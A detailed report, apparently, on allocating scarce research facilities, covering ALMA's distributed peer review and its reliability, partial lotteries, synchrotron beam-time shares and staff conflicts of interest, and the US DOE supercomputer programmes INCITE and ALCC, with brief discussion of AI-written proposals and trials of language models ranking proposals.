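Averaging helps, because what reviewers have in common adds up while their individual quirks partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from the theory of psychological tests, gives the reliability of the average of k independent reviewers:

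R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For ten reviewers and r = 0.20, R is about 0.72. This is the expected correlation between the average of these ten reviewers and the average of another ten who judged the same proposals. ALMA's correlation is probably slightly lower, at about 0.65, because a proposal's rank also depends on the other nine proposals in the set.

At either value, two separate sets of ten reviewers choosing the best 15 per cent of proposals would agree on only about half of their choices. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) describes similar tests with real papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent a sample of submissions to two committees, and the second rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

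### Agreement and accuracy

The Spearman–Brown formula can't reliably be applied to the figures after discussion, because it assumes that reviewers judge independently, and after a discussion they no longer do. It would make panels look much better, since an agreement of 0.63 to 0.71 implies a correlation of about 0.40 to 0.61, which would give a panel of seven a reliability of 0.82 to 0.92. But if one panel member says confidently that a target is too faint to observe, and the other six lower their scores, agreement rises by the same amount whether that member is right or wrong.

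Discussion at ALMA changed results. Of the proposals in the top 15 per cent on panel members' first marks, 31 per cent would have dropped out of it after the meeting. Nobody knows whether the proposals that replaced them were better. A meeting makes the members of one panel more consistent with each other, but the result still depends on who is on the panel. Other studies gave the same proposals to several panels and found that the panels could reach substantially different results even when each agreed internally.

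Independent reviewers could agree perfectly and still all be wrong. Reliability is whether another group would make the same choice, and validity is whether the choice is good. Arbuzov and colleagues illustrated the difference by simulating conference review in which polished presentation impressed every reviewer, whatever the quality of the work. The share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept rose from about 50 to 56 per cent, but the choices got worse. For papers between the top 3 and 10 per cent in true quality, the chance of acceptance fell from 75 to 66 per cent.

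Carpenter and Corvillón's evidence supports the claim that applicants can replace panels without making the ranking noisier than panel members' own first marks. It cannot show that either system finds the best science. Testing that would require following what the chosen projects discovered and estimating what the rejected ones would have found, which they did not attempt.

### More reviewers, coarser scores or a lottery

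The most direct way to reduce noise is to collect more opinions. The table applies the Spearman–Brown formula to ALMA's level of reviewer agreement and a round of 1,600 proposals.

| Reviews per proposal | Reliability of the average | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 4,800 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 11,200 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 32,000 |
| 35 | 0.90 | 56,000 |

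The first few reviewers improve reliability much more than later ones. Going from one reviewer to ten raises it by about 0.5, while the next ten add only about 0.12. To reach a reliability of 0.9, each ALMA reviewer would have to read 35 proposals instead of ten, which would remove much of the relief from panel work. Adding reviewers also does not reduce a bias that all of them share.

Alison Hatt, whose study of review practices is discussed above, recommends coarser scores, according to Physics Today. Reviewers would sort proposals into a few broad grades without trying to separate the fortieth proposal from the forty-first. This adds no information, and loses some if the grades are too broad, but a facility can no longer present a small and probably accidental difference in scores as a difference in merit.

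Coarse grades leave many ties, which Hatt would settle with a partial lottery among proposals in the middle of the ranking. Suppose ALMA has 1,600 proposals and 240 places. It might accept the top 100, reject the bottom 1,000 and draw the other 140 winners from the remaining 500, giving each of those a 28 per cent chance. Hatt favours the lottery partly because it also removes any bias left after anonymous review from the choice within that group.

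A lottery also has drawbacks. Ten reviews contain some information even about proposals in the middle of the list, and drawing lots discards it. Noise still affects which proposals fall just inside or outside the middle group, although it matters less at each of these borders than at a single cut-off. A lottery may also attract more applications, since a merely decent proposal would have a 28 per cent chance. Merrifield and Saari feared that astronomers were already treating the process this way and submitting extra proposals as "more lottery tickets". Under distributed review, each extra proposal obliges the applicant to review ten others, so a lottery may work better combined with it than alone.

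A lottery confined to a narrow middle group of proposals seems a reasonable compromise for a pool as noisy as ALMA's. It would do little to lower the quality of the selection if reviewers cannot tell those proposals apart, which a facility could check beforehand by having a second set of reviewers judge them.

### Applicants as judges of their rivals

Many astronomers dislike the new system. "I have yet to meet someone who says distributed peer review is great," Meredith MacGregor of Johns Hopkins University told Physics Today. Critics object that reviewers don't discuss the proposals, that students may judge senior scientists, that proposals on unusual topics may not reach anyone who understands them, and that reviewers compete for telescope time with the people they judge.

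The complaint about students has the weakest support. In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to rate other reviewers' comments without seeing the ranks or knowing who had written the comments. They rated 54 per cent as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as low, and rated students' comments about as highly as those of senior astronomers. Only 21 per cent of reviewers took part. In the ESO trial, by contrast, graduate students seldom wrote comments that applicants found very helpful. But Nando Patat, who runs ESO's proposal office, told Physics Today that, if anything, junior scientists give better feedback. Any difference in quality between students' and senior astronomers' comments is probably small.

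Unusual topics are a more serious difficulty. According to Donovan Meyer and colleagues, about 90 per cent of ALMA's assignments in 2021 matched the reviewer's expertise, a rate that is hard to achieve when seven people must cover a broad field. But about one review in ten was still poorly matched, and the share is presumably higher for unconventional proposals.

Carpenter, who defends the system, acknowledged to Physics Today that discussion can help, because reviewers sometimes misunderstand a proposal and change their opinion when others explain it. Without a chair or colleagues to notice careless work, the observatory has to check some 16,000 reviews a round itself. Applicants are also more likely to receive a bad review. If a tenth of all reviews are poor, an applicant who receives ten has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one poor review (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Under the panels, the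 same rate of poor reports would have affected only one applicant in ten. This may explain part of the frustration, since people remember the worst comment they received.

Because reviewers compete with the applicants they review, they may also mark down strong rivals, or several applicants may agree to review each other favourably. Computer scientists call such groups collusion rings. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who has advised both ALMA and ESO, studies how to detect them.

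Reviewers at ALMA are unlikely to gain much by sabotaging rivals or favoring friends. Each sees ten of about 1,600 proposals, of which one or two would have won time, so pushing them all to the bottom barely improves the reviewer's own chances. A friend who moves a proposal from fifth place to first improves its average rank by only 0.4, because nine other people also judge it. Reviewers also agree with each other at least as much as panel members did before their meetings, and they would agree less if many of them sabotaged strong proposals. Occasional abuse could still escape notice, and Carpenter and Corvillón did not test for it.

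The same behaviour would benefit reviewers much more in a small pool. If 30 teams competed for five awards and each reviewed ten proposals, every reviewer would judge about a third of the competition and could probably guess who wrote each proposal. A pool for alignment research at a shared AI facility might be about that size. Matching reviewers to proposals by expertise, which critics rightly want, makes the problem worse because the people who best understand a proposal are often its closest competitors or friends of its authors.

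Gemini faced the same worries in 2014 as it prepared to introduce distributed review. In *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program*, Mason, Côté and colleagues (2014) describe consulting astronomers about a plan to let applicants judge monthly requests for short observations. Some wanted to penalise reviewers whose grades differed most from everyone else's, while others feared this would punish sincere dissent. Gemini decided to expect reviewers to be honest and watch for signs of abuse.

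Another solution is to remove the temptation by dividing applicants into groups and letting each person judge only proposals from outside their own group. If each group has a fixed number of awards, reviewers' rankings cannot affect their own chances. However, a group with many excellent proposals then receives no more awards than a weak one. This method also does not stop two people in different groups from trading favours, so a facility would still need to assign proposals unpredictably and look for suspicious patterns.

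### AI-written proposals and limits on applications

Generative AI has made proposals easier to write, while people still do most of the reviewing. Webb received its record number of proposals under these conditions, though nobody has shown that AI caused the increase. STScI, which runs Webb, does not prohibit AI tools (*JWST Guidelines and Checklist for Proposal Preparation*), but it "strongly discouraged" using them to construct Cycle 5 proposals (*JWST Preparation of the PDF Attachment*). Applicants had to disclose any use alongside their references or be disqualified (*JWST New and Important Features*). Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz add that proposals must not cite papers that an AI has invented.

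Disclosure rules help reviewers know what they are reading, but they rely on applicants' honesty and do not reduce the number of proposals. Undisclosed help with the prose is hard to prove, unlike an invented reference.

ALMA also lets applicants use AI, provided they take responsibility for the content, but it has not seen a comparable surge in proposals. It received 1,595 in 2025, fewer than in 2019. The duty to review may have discouraged weak applications, as Merrifield and Saari predicted, but ALMA has also encouraged fewer and longer projects, and the two telescopes serve different astronomers. The duty to review would be a weaker deterrent if applicants also let AI write their reviews.

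Some organisations limit applications directly. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, accepts no more than six a year from any one lead scientist. For 2027 the machine-learning conferences ICLR and CVPR cap submissions at 20 and 25 papers per author. These conference caps are high enough to have little effect. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that fewer than 0.2 per cent of ICLR's authors had exceeded 20 papers in the previous round.

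Their simulation suggests that a stricter limit, allowing each lead author to submit only their two best papers, would cut reviewers' workload by 24 per cent but keep about 6 per cent of the best papers from being reviewed. ICLR also restricts authors who have never published at a major conference. In the simulation, this rule cut the workload by only about 4 per cent, and newcomers led 76 per cent of the papers it blocked.

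Arbuzov and colleagues propose reviewing papers in three stages. An AI first returns papers that are badly written or contain basic errors. People who submitted other papers then rank short summaries of the rest in sets of ten, much as ALMA's applicants do. Twenty people judge each summary, and only the top 30 per cent of submissions receive full reviews. In the simulation, this takes 3.4 hours of expert time per paper, compared with 6 now, and raises the chance of acceptance for papers between the top 3 and 10 per cent in quality from 74 to 95.5 per cent.

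The plan gets most of its advantage from collecting many quick judgements instead of three slow ones, which fits the reliability calculation above. But nobody has measured how well people judge such summaries. The simulation assumes that a quick ranking is as accurate as a full review is today. If it is three times as noisy, the 95.5 per cent falls to 85.8, which is still better than under the current system. The model leaves out cheating, and it cannot show whether short summaries favour safe ideas that are easy to explain. Most rejected authors would receive no written review from another researcher, only the AI's report and, if their paper reached the ranking stage, its approximate rank. A facility could use a similar sequence for long proposals, but would need to test it on a real round first.

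Even less evidence supports replacing human reviewers with AI. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents score a proposal and another combines their reports. It reports an accuracy of 87 per cent in identifying accepted Hubble proposals. But the researchers had only the abstracts of successful proposals, because most observatories keep rejected ones confidential. They made the "rejected" examples by deleting and shuffling sentences and replacing exact figures with vague words. The system therefore learned nothing about real rejections, and its score measures how well it tells intact abstracts from damaged ones, whereas an allocation committee has to choose among intact proposals that are nearly all good.

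Wang and colleagues also had an AI rewrite proposals in response to the system's comments, and the acceptance rate rose by 66 per cent after two rounds. The same language model wrote and judged the revisions, so they may only have moved closer to what that model scores highly. An earlier ESO pilot, which they cite, used two versions of ChatGPT to score and rewrite five real proposals and found little benefit. Newer models are far more capable than those in either study and might do better. To test this, an observatory could run a newer model alongside its reviewers for a full round, including the rejected proposals, and compare the model's ranking with those of two separate groups of astronomers.

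## Sharing beam time between builders, staff and outsiders at synchrotrons

Synchrotrons produce X-rays by bending the path of electrons circling a ring at close to the speed of light. The X-rays leave the ring along beamlines, each a separate instrument with its own detectors and staff. Scientists use the beamlines to work out the structure of proteins, for instance, or to watch what happens inside a battery as it charges. About 30 large synchrotrons operate around the world, and they usually count beam time in eight-hour shifts.

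The beamlines of one synchrotron can have different owners. An outside team may have paid for a beamline and hold a right to much of its time. The staff who run the beamline also use it for their own research, companies buy shifts, and scientists with no ties to the facility, known as general users, apply for the remaining time. Telescopes have similar arrangements, but synchrotron access policies specify more fully how much time each group may use.

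### A proposal at NSLS-II

NSLS-II's *Proposal Evaluation* describes how this synchrotron, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, handles a general user's proposal. Beamline staff first check whether the experiment is feasible. A panel of outside scientists then judges it, giving 45 per cent of the weight to the importance of the research, 40 per cent to the quality of the experimental plan and 15 per cent to indirect benefits to society, such as training. The panels meet in February, June and October and recommend how many shifts a team should receive in the coming cycle and over the whole life of the proposal.

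Panels score proposals from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. According to NSLS-II's *Proposal Scoring*, staff rescale each panel's scores to an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A proposal that needs two beamlines may go to two panels, and each beamline uses the score from its own panel, so a team can get time on one but not the other. Proposals that score 4.0 or worse expire immediately. If this rule applies to the rescaled scores, and those scores follow a bell curve, it removes fewer than one proposal in 700.

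Each beamline's shifts go to proposals in order of score. NSLS-II's *Beam Time Allocation* says that when several proposals score close to the cut-off, the allocation panel may consider whether the applicants are new, whether returning users came well prepared, and whether they have published their earlier work. These considerations can conflict, since a newcomer has no record at the facility. The partial lottery that Alison Hatt recommends could also settle such cases. Management approves the allocations, and the lead beamline scientist sets the dates.

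The European synchrotron in Grenoble (ESRF) follows similar steps with 13 panels. According to ESRF's *Proposal Review*, it also considers the balance between countries so that each funder gets a fair scientific return, which matters for any facility with several national funders. A good proposal may therefore lose to a slightly weaker one from a country that has received little time.

### Who holds which share

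The panels' rankings govern only part of a beamline's time. At NSLS-II, management first consults beamline staff and decides how much time to set aside for maintenance, upgrades and technical tests. The percentages in the access policy apply to the remaining time. Partners, who contribute equipment or help run a beamline, can receive part of that remaining time, and beamline managers can give another part to their own staff.

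Other facilities divide beam time differently. In 2004, NSLS, the predecessor of NSLS-II, guaranteed general users a minimum amount of beam time. The Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, sets the terms for partner-run beamlines in its *BES Light Source Partnership Model* (2023). At ESRF, 13 outside groups operate their own beamlines, mostly for particular countries. *UV-CD12* describes a beamline in Karlsruhe that was a gift from Britain.

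| Facility | General users | Builders, partners and donors | Staff or management |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSLS, 2004 | at least 25% | the rest | no separate share |
| NSLS-II | at least 50% | up to 35% | up to 15% |
| Advanced Photon Source, most partner beamlines | at least 50% | up to 50% | no separate share |
| SSRL | no fixed minimum | generally up to 50% | staff up to 20%, director up to 15% |
| ESRF, beamlines run by outside groups | one third | two thirds | no separate share |
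| *UV-CD12* | 30% | 20% | 40%, for the institute that runs it |

The remaining 10 per cent at Karlsruhe went to maintenance. British scientists held their 20 per cent for five years without having to pass peer review first, although a committee evaluated their projects afterwards.

General users' share of beam time has grown in the United States, from a guaranteed quarter at the old NSLS to half at its successor. The Advanced Photon Source raised its minimum for general users to 50 per cent in response to new expectations for partner beamlines from the US Department of Energy's Office of Basic Energy Sciences, which funds the synchrotron.

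Guaranteeing outsiders a minimum share of time on every beamline protects them better than guaranteeing an average share across the whole facility. Suppose a synchrotron has two beamlines with 300 shifts each, one popular and one not. If it promised outsiders 50 per cent of its total time, managers could keep that promise by giving them all 300 shifts on the unpopular beamline and none on the popular one.

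The time guaranteed to general users can shrink even when their percentage is fixed. If an NSLS-II beamline runs for 300 shifts and technical work takes 60, general users are guaranteed half of the remaining 240, or 120 shifts. If technical work takes 120, they are guaranteed only 90. NSLS-II's management reviews the use of technical time every cycle to make sure it is justified.

SSRL limits the beam time that other groups can take instead of guaranteeing general users a minimum. Its limits for partners, staff and the director add up to 85 per cent, and confidential commercial research may take another 15. The limits do not all apply to the same total and the categories overlap, so they would not normally leave general users with no time, but they offer less certainty than a guarantee of half the beam time.

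The value of a reserved share also depends on who may apply for it. Members of a partnership at the Advanced Photon Source may compete for general-user time on their own beamline. If a partner holds 150 of 300 shifts and wins another 30 in the open competition, it ends up with 60 per cent, and other scientists get 40. At the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, teams that built a beamline may not apply for general-user time on it unless their written agreement allows it. The first rule favours the best proposals, whoever makes them, while the second ensures that outsiders receive the time set aside for them. A pool for safety research would need the second kind of rule if capability teams could easily describe their projects as safety work.

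Partners can lose their share of beam time. Under NSLS-II's *Partner User Agreements*, most terms last no more than three years, and to renew, a partner must show that it still needs the time. The Advanced Photon Source reviews the scientific output of partner beamlines at least every five years. A partner with a poor review has one or two years to improve before a second review, and if it fails again, the facility ends the partnership within a year. Partners that paid for an instrument would be unlikely to accept less notice, but an unproductive team could keep its shifts for several years.

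Synchrotrons differ on whether companies that pay to keep their results private must go through peer review. SSRL sends confidential proposals to its panels, lets companies withhold details of their samples, and requires them to disclose the significant results within five years of finishing their analysis. The Advanced Light Source skips the review, and management usually grants the time from the director's discretionary share. PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg, gives commercial customers priority in the schedule. Scientists lose little time to this while companies buy few shifts, but if commercial demand grew, scientists would need a cap like SSRL's to protect their share.

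### Near misses, long projects and blocks

A proposal that wins no time at NSLS-II has a somewhat better chance in the next cycle, because staff improve its score by 0.21 points when they allocate time, a practice they call ageing. A proposal can receive this credit only once, and loses it after winning time. The Advanced Light Source improves scores by 0.2 after a first failure.

The credit has a larger effect than its size suggests because NSLS-II's rescaling packs scores closely together. If scores follow a bell curve and a beamline has room for the best quarter of proposals, the cut-off is about 2.16. A proposal that scores 2.35 ranks behind about 38 per cent of the others and fails. The credit improves its score to 2.14, so it succeeds in the next cycle if the cut-off stays the same. An average proposal improves from 2.5 to 2.29 and still fails. The credit adds no shifts, so another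 team loses its place, and the cut-off gets tighter if many applicants have credits. The credit mainly lets teams near the cut-off, whose proposals reviewers can barely tell apart, take turns.

Ageing works because a proposal stays valid after the round in which the panel reviewed it. Proposals at the Advanced Light Source generally last four cycles, or two years. SSRL also allows up to two years, over six scheduling periods, and ESRF sets limits of six months to three years, depending on the type of project. Teams can return several times without writing a new proposal, and panels have less to read. But established projects then compete with new ones for the same shifts, so facilities need a way to stop projects that produce little.

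SSRL's panels may change a project's rating or shifts after seeing its progress. Synchrotron SOLEIL, near Paris, has stricter rules, set out in its *Ranking of proposals*. SOLEIL rejects a team's next proposal if the team fails, without good reason, to report on its experiment. The panel also rejects a continuation project if the team has published nothing within two years of its first experiment, unless a detailed report explains why. Without that exception, the rule would punish teams whose difficult experiments gave no publishable result.

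Protein crystallographers often need many short visits instead of one long one. At SSRL, researchers who share a university or other affiliation can form a block allocation group, which submits one proposal and divides the time among its own projects. At the Australian Synchrotron, several laboratories submit a joint application for a whole year, as *MX2* describes. If one laboratory's crystals fail to grow, another can use its slot without a new review.

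Under block allocation, the panel judges a group's programme, and the group's members decide whose samples go first. This may leave less time for scientists outside the group. In an undated notice in Times Higher Education, ESRF said that about 30 per cent of its crystallography time was open to scientists outside the blocks, and it encouraged neighbouring institutions to combine their requests.

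### Delays, scores and later results

These protections are of little use to someone who needs data soon. In *Generic Rolling Access to Synchrotron Radiation Facilities*, Dey, Bagschik and colleagues (2025) put the average wait between proposal and beam time at about nine months where a synchrotron issues two calls a year, and six months where it issues three. They do not publish the data behind these averages, but the averages are plausible given the calendar. ESRF takes 10 to 12 weeks to announce its decisions, and an experiment then has to fit into a schedule that covers months. A rejected team may have to wait six months to apply again, so a doctoral student can lose more than a year.

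Many facilities keep some rapid-access time for urgent work. Dey and colleagues are testing a system on five PETRA III beamlines that accepts all proposals, urgent or not, at any time. They expect it to cut the average wait to about two months and support this estimate with a simulation of 450 invented requests.

It is harder to tell whether the wait and the reviewing lead to a good choice of experiments. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, compared reviewers' rankings with later publications at the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, which allocates neutron beams much as synchrotrons allocate X-rays. Across accepted proposals on three instruments over 20 rounds, the rankings did not clearly separate projects that produced many papers from those that produced none.

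They also calculated a score for each round,

M = Σ(1 − Rᵢ)nᵢ / Σnᵢ,

where Rᵢ is a proposal's rank, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and nᵢ is the number of papers it led to. A paper that drew on several proposals counts as a fraction for each. If rank and publication were unrelated, M would be about 0.5, and if only the top proposals led to papers, it would be close to 1. The reviewers' rankings averaged 0.474 on one instrument and 0.514 on another, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 between rounds.

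These figures are weak evidence of whether the panels were right to reject the other proposals, because a rejected experiment produces no data to publish. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery. At most three people review each proposal. If they agree only as much as ALMA's reviewers do, their average score has a reliability of about 0.43, so even if they can judge well which projects will succeed, the rankings would reflect that judgment only weakly. Still, the study suggests that facilities should not give much weight to the order of proposals that are all good enough to win.

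Ding and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025, compare every pair of proposals within a round. Its rankings predicted papers no better than the reviewers' did, averaging 0.481 and 0.542 on the same two instruments. Ding's team estimated that the model's rankings cost less than 0.3 per cent as much as the reviewers'.

*Evaluating the cross-disciplinary utility of anonymizing applications for scientific equipment* (Kingsley, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compares who won time before and after four organisations in an Australian trial hid applicants' names. Gender and seniority had made little difference beforehand at most of them. At Australia's neutron facility, junior and senior researchers both had a success rate of 61 per cent. After the facility hid names, the rate rose to 78 per cent for early-career researchers and fell to 50 per cent for the rest, according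 to Times Higher Education's *Anonymised applications ‘aid early career access to research kit’*.

Anonymity thus created a gap in favour of junior researchers at a facility that previously had none. Reviewers may have been letting a strong record make up for a weaker proposal, though the mix of proposals may also have changed. Whether the new result is fairer depends on how well a team's record predicts a successful experiment. Many synchrotrons assume that the record is predictive. Synchrotron SOLEIL, for example, eliminates teams that lack the capacity to carry out their experiments, and treats a team's publications as evidence of that capacity.

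### When the operator is also a competitor

Beamline scientists need research time of their own, partly to stay expert in the instrument and attract collaborators. But they also influence whether outsiders get time on it. At NSLS-II, only proposals that staff consider feasible go to the panels, so staff can stop a rival's proposal before any outside scientist reads it. The user office at the Advanced Light Source consults the beamline scientist when it allocates time. Staff at the Canadian Light Source can use applicants' publication records to score a team's capability, according to *Design and implementation of a user office system*.

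There appears to be no published study of how often staff misuse this influence, or whether their proposals succeed more often than comparable outsiders' do. Staff would have an advantage even if everyone behaved well, because they know the facility better. Under NSLS-II's marking guide, an experimental plan gets the best mark, a 1, only if it shows "optimal understanding of facility resources". A plan that would benefit from staff guidance gets a 3. Since the plan carries 40 per cent of the weight, that difference is worth 0.8 points before rescaling, nearly four times the ageing credit.

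Reviewers have good reason to reward such knowledge, because a badly planned experiment wastes shifts. Facilities can reduce the advantage by sharing what their staff know. *SESAME*, a study of an international synchrotron in the Middle East, reports that the facility strongly encourages applicants to talk to beamline scientists before applying. This helps newcomers most, although they may have to describe their best idea to a potential competitor. Outside researchers at a shared AI facility would be in the same position if they relied on its engineers to explain the models and internal tools.

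If staff have a limited share of beam time, they don't have to take every shift from outsiders. SSRL limits staff access to 60 shifts a year per scientist, equivalent to 20 days of continuous use, and to 20 per cent of a general-user beamline. The NSLS-II *User Access Policy* sets a limit of 15 per cent, but it is looser because staff can also join general-user and partner proposals. The old NSLS let staff join a group with a guaranteed share only if they had helped to raise the group's outside funding and the facility's chair agreed.

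Outside panels, rather than the people who run the beamline, judge the science in proposals. SSRL's panels include scientists from other synchrotrons, who understand the technique but don't work on the instrument. Panel members at the Advanced Light Source may not discuss their own or their collaborators' proposals, and may not discuss or vote on any that compete directly with their own research. The facility's *Proposal Review Conflict of Interest Policy* also covers family members, close friends and colleagues. In a small field, such strict rules could exclude most of the people who understand a proposal, which is one reason to recruit reviewers from other facilities.

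Discretionary time gets less scrutiny. NSLS-II reviews it only after the experiments, when it is too late to give the shifts back to a displaced user. A critical review may still restrain managers in later cycles. A scientific advisory committee also periodically examines how the facility has awarded and used all its beam time.

At NSLS-II, applicants who feel unfairly treated have five working days to submit a point-by-point appeal, which goes to the panel's chair unless staff find an administrative error. The Advanced Light Source can appoint a committee of users, scientific advisers and staff to look into a dispute. At both facilities, a director who is also responsible for the beamline staff makes the final decision.

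## Fixed shares for different purposes on United States supercomputers

The US Department of Energy (DOE) divides time on its largest supercomputers according to what the computing is for, whereas synchrotrons divide beam time mainly according to who built and runs each instrument. Reviewers compare each project only with others in the same share. Two of these supercomputers are Frontier, at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, and Aurora, at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago. Each consists of thousands of nodes, separate computers that can work together on one problem. The facilities count time in node-hours, so using 100 nodes for ten hours takes 1,000 node-hours. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley has a less powerful machine, Perlmutter.

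### Who sets the shares

Three programmes share Frontier and Aurora. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is for very large projects in any field of science. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) serves the department's own priorities, including the response to national emergencies. It is named after Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the DOE office that funds all three facilities. The facilities' directors control the third programme, a smaller reserve. The table takes the current split for Frontier and Aurora from *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) and the split for Perlmutter from NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

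| Pool | Share of time | Purpose | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | Very large projects in any science | Facility managers, after independent panels rank proposals |
| ALCC | 30% of Frontier and Aurora, 10% of Perlmutter | DOE and national priorities | DOE officials, after outside review |
| Directors' reserves | 10% of each machine | Trial projects and the facility's own aims | Facility management |
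| Mission science | 80% of Perlmutter | Research for DOE's Office of Science | DOE programme managers |

Until 2009, INCITE had 80 per cent of the time on the supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy* (Helland, 2009) presented DOE's new ranges: 60 to 85 per cent for INCITE, 5 to 30 per cent for ALCC and up to 10 per cent for the facility directors. The head of ASCR would set ALCC's exact share with advice from the directors. A committee that had examined INCITE wanted DOE to select projects for its own mission separately from those for open science.

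The shares have since moved in the department's favour. In 2020, ALCC had 20 per cent of Summit, Frontier's predecessor, and a DOE project to prepare software for the next machines had up to 10 per cent, according to Parete-Koon (2021). ALCC now has 30 per cent, the most that the 2009 policy allowed. INCITE has 60 per cent, which was its minimum under that policy but is now a maximum, since its current rules say "up to" 60 per cent. INCITE's share has fallen by a quarter, but its users may not have felt the loss because each machine has been far more powerful than the last.

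The percentages apply only to the hours that a facility considers allocatable. Frontier's 9,856 nodes would provide about 86 million node-hours if they ran nonstop all year. INCITE awarded 37 million for 2026 and described this as 60 per cent, which implies that the facility counted only about 62 million as allocatable. The remaining hours are presumably lost to maintenance, breakdowns and nodes that sit idle until enough are free for a large job.

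DOE has more control over project selection in ALCC than in INCITE. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora from July 2026 to June 2027. Outside experts review the proposals, and specialists from the facilities check the computing. A working group of DOE officials then chooses projects for their quality, computational merit and fit with departmental and national priorities. The group can therefore pass over a project that reviewers favoured for one that matters more to DOE. In the 2024–25 cycle, no project could request more than a quarter of ALCC's hours on any machine, according to DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*.

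### INCITE's 2026 round

INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and made 75 awards (INCITE, 2025). The awards included about 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier to study a protein on the surface of HIV, and a million on Aurora to build AI models for materials research. Berrill and colleagues, who count 142 proposals, value the average award at several million dollars.

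The panels cover different scientific disciplines, and 109 experts served on them in this round. Under the programme's rules (INCITE, 2024), each proposal has one primary and two secondary reviewers. The panel then meets in person to discuss every proposal and give it a final rating and ranking. At least half of the panel members are senior figures such as department heads or fellows of scientific societies, and 10 to 15 per cent usually work outside the United States. A separate panel may also assess projects that rely heavily on data or AI.

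An awards committee of managers from the two facilities selects the projects. It starts from the panels' rankings but may also consider other aims, such as bringing in communities that seldom use supercomputers. Unlike Webb's panels, it can give a project less time than the team requested, and applicants make this easier by tying each block of hours to a milestone. Berrill and colleagues add that all projects need DOE approval. Bykov (2025), in *OLCF User Meeting*, did not mention that condition when describing the same process eight months earlier, though it may already have existed. Applicants can appeal procedural or clerical errors, but not the judgement of their science.

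Competition for INCITE time is much milder than for time on Webb. Applicants requested 2.2 times the available hours on Frontier, 1.8 times on Aurora and 2.8 times on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine that INCITE no longer offers. The programme accepted 46 per cent of new proposals and renewed 19 of 20 continuing projects. Fewer teams can apply, because INCITE expects requests of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours for work that no other machine could handle.

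The panels judged 88 per cent of the proposals, or about 125, to be meritorious. If all 75 winners were among them, about 50 teams with meritorious proposals received nothing. Only a larger pool of computer time or smaller awards would have reduced that number.

### Testing whether the code is ready

An inefficient program can waste thousands of processors for weeks, whereas a weak telescope proposal may waste a night. INCITE therefore has computing specialists, including at least one from each facility, assess whether every team is ready to use the machine. In its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, INCITE asks for performance data from the software the team will use, run on problems like those the team intends to solve.

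Much of this evidence concerns scaling, or how well a program uses extra nodes. In a strong-scaling test, the problem stays the same size while the number of nodes grows. Suppose a simulation takes ten hours on 100 nodes, and so uses 1,000 node-hours. On 1,000 nodes, it would ideally take one hour. If it takes two, it uses 2,000 node-hours, and its efficiency falls to 50 per cent. In a weak-scaling test, the problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the running time should stay the same.

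INCITE also looks for projects that need a substantial part of the machine, typically 20 per cent or more of its processors, memory or another resource. On Frontier, 20 per cent is about 1,970 nodes, or nearly 7,900 GPU accelerators. A team that needs thousands of smaller simulations can still qualify if it must finish them quickly and has software to manage them all. An alignment group that wanted to train many small models under different conditions would have to show that it met both requirements or apply to another pool.

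A proposal needs a strong scientific ranking to win an award, but a poor readiness report can still block it. This seems likely to favour established teams, which already have software that runs on large machines, results from earlier awards and programmers who know the hardware. INCITE's reviewers also know who the applicants are and assess the team's qualifications. Berrill and colleagues advise applicants that readiness reviewers look favourably on teams that include the developers of their software. A researcher with a better idea but no such colleagues may therefore lose to a more experienced group.

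INCITE offers newcomers start-up time from the directors' reserves so that they can adapt their software and collect performance data. Teams can request this time throughout the year, though INCITE advises requesting it at least two months before its call for proposals closes. If the panels like a project that is not ready, the awards committee may arrange a preliminary award, usually from the same reserves, so that the team can prepare a later application. Applicants who cannot test at full scale may still succeed if they explain convincingly how they will reach it.

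A typical project from Oak Ridge's reserve gets 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. That would run a fifth of the machine for about eight to ten hours, enough for a set of scaling tests if the software already works. But the grant does not pay a programmer to rewrite software for unfamiliar chips, which may take months and is a more expensive obstacle for newcomers than getting computer time. It is hard to say how many good projects INCITE loses this way, because Berrill and colleagues' results do not separate proposals that failed on merit from those that failed on readiness.

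### A protected share for early-career researchers

Since 2022, INCITE has committed 10 per cent of its allocatable time to an early-career track. Applicants must have earned their doctorate within the past ten years (the cut-off for the 2027 round is 31 December 2016) and must never have led an INCITE project. Eligible applicants choose the track on the ordinary application form.

Early-career researchers' proposals to INCITE go through the same scientific panels and readiness review as all others. INCITE tells panellists to judge only merit and not to favour a proposal because a junior researcher leads it. The programme's managers then separately consider the early-career proposals that the panels judged good enough, so being in the track does not help a weak proposal.

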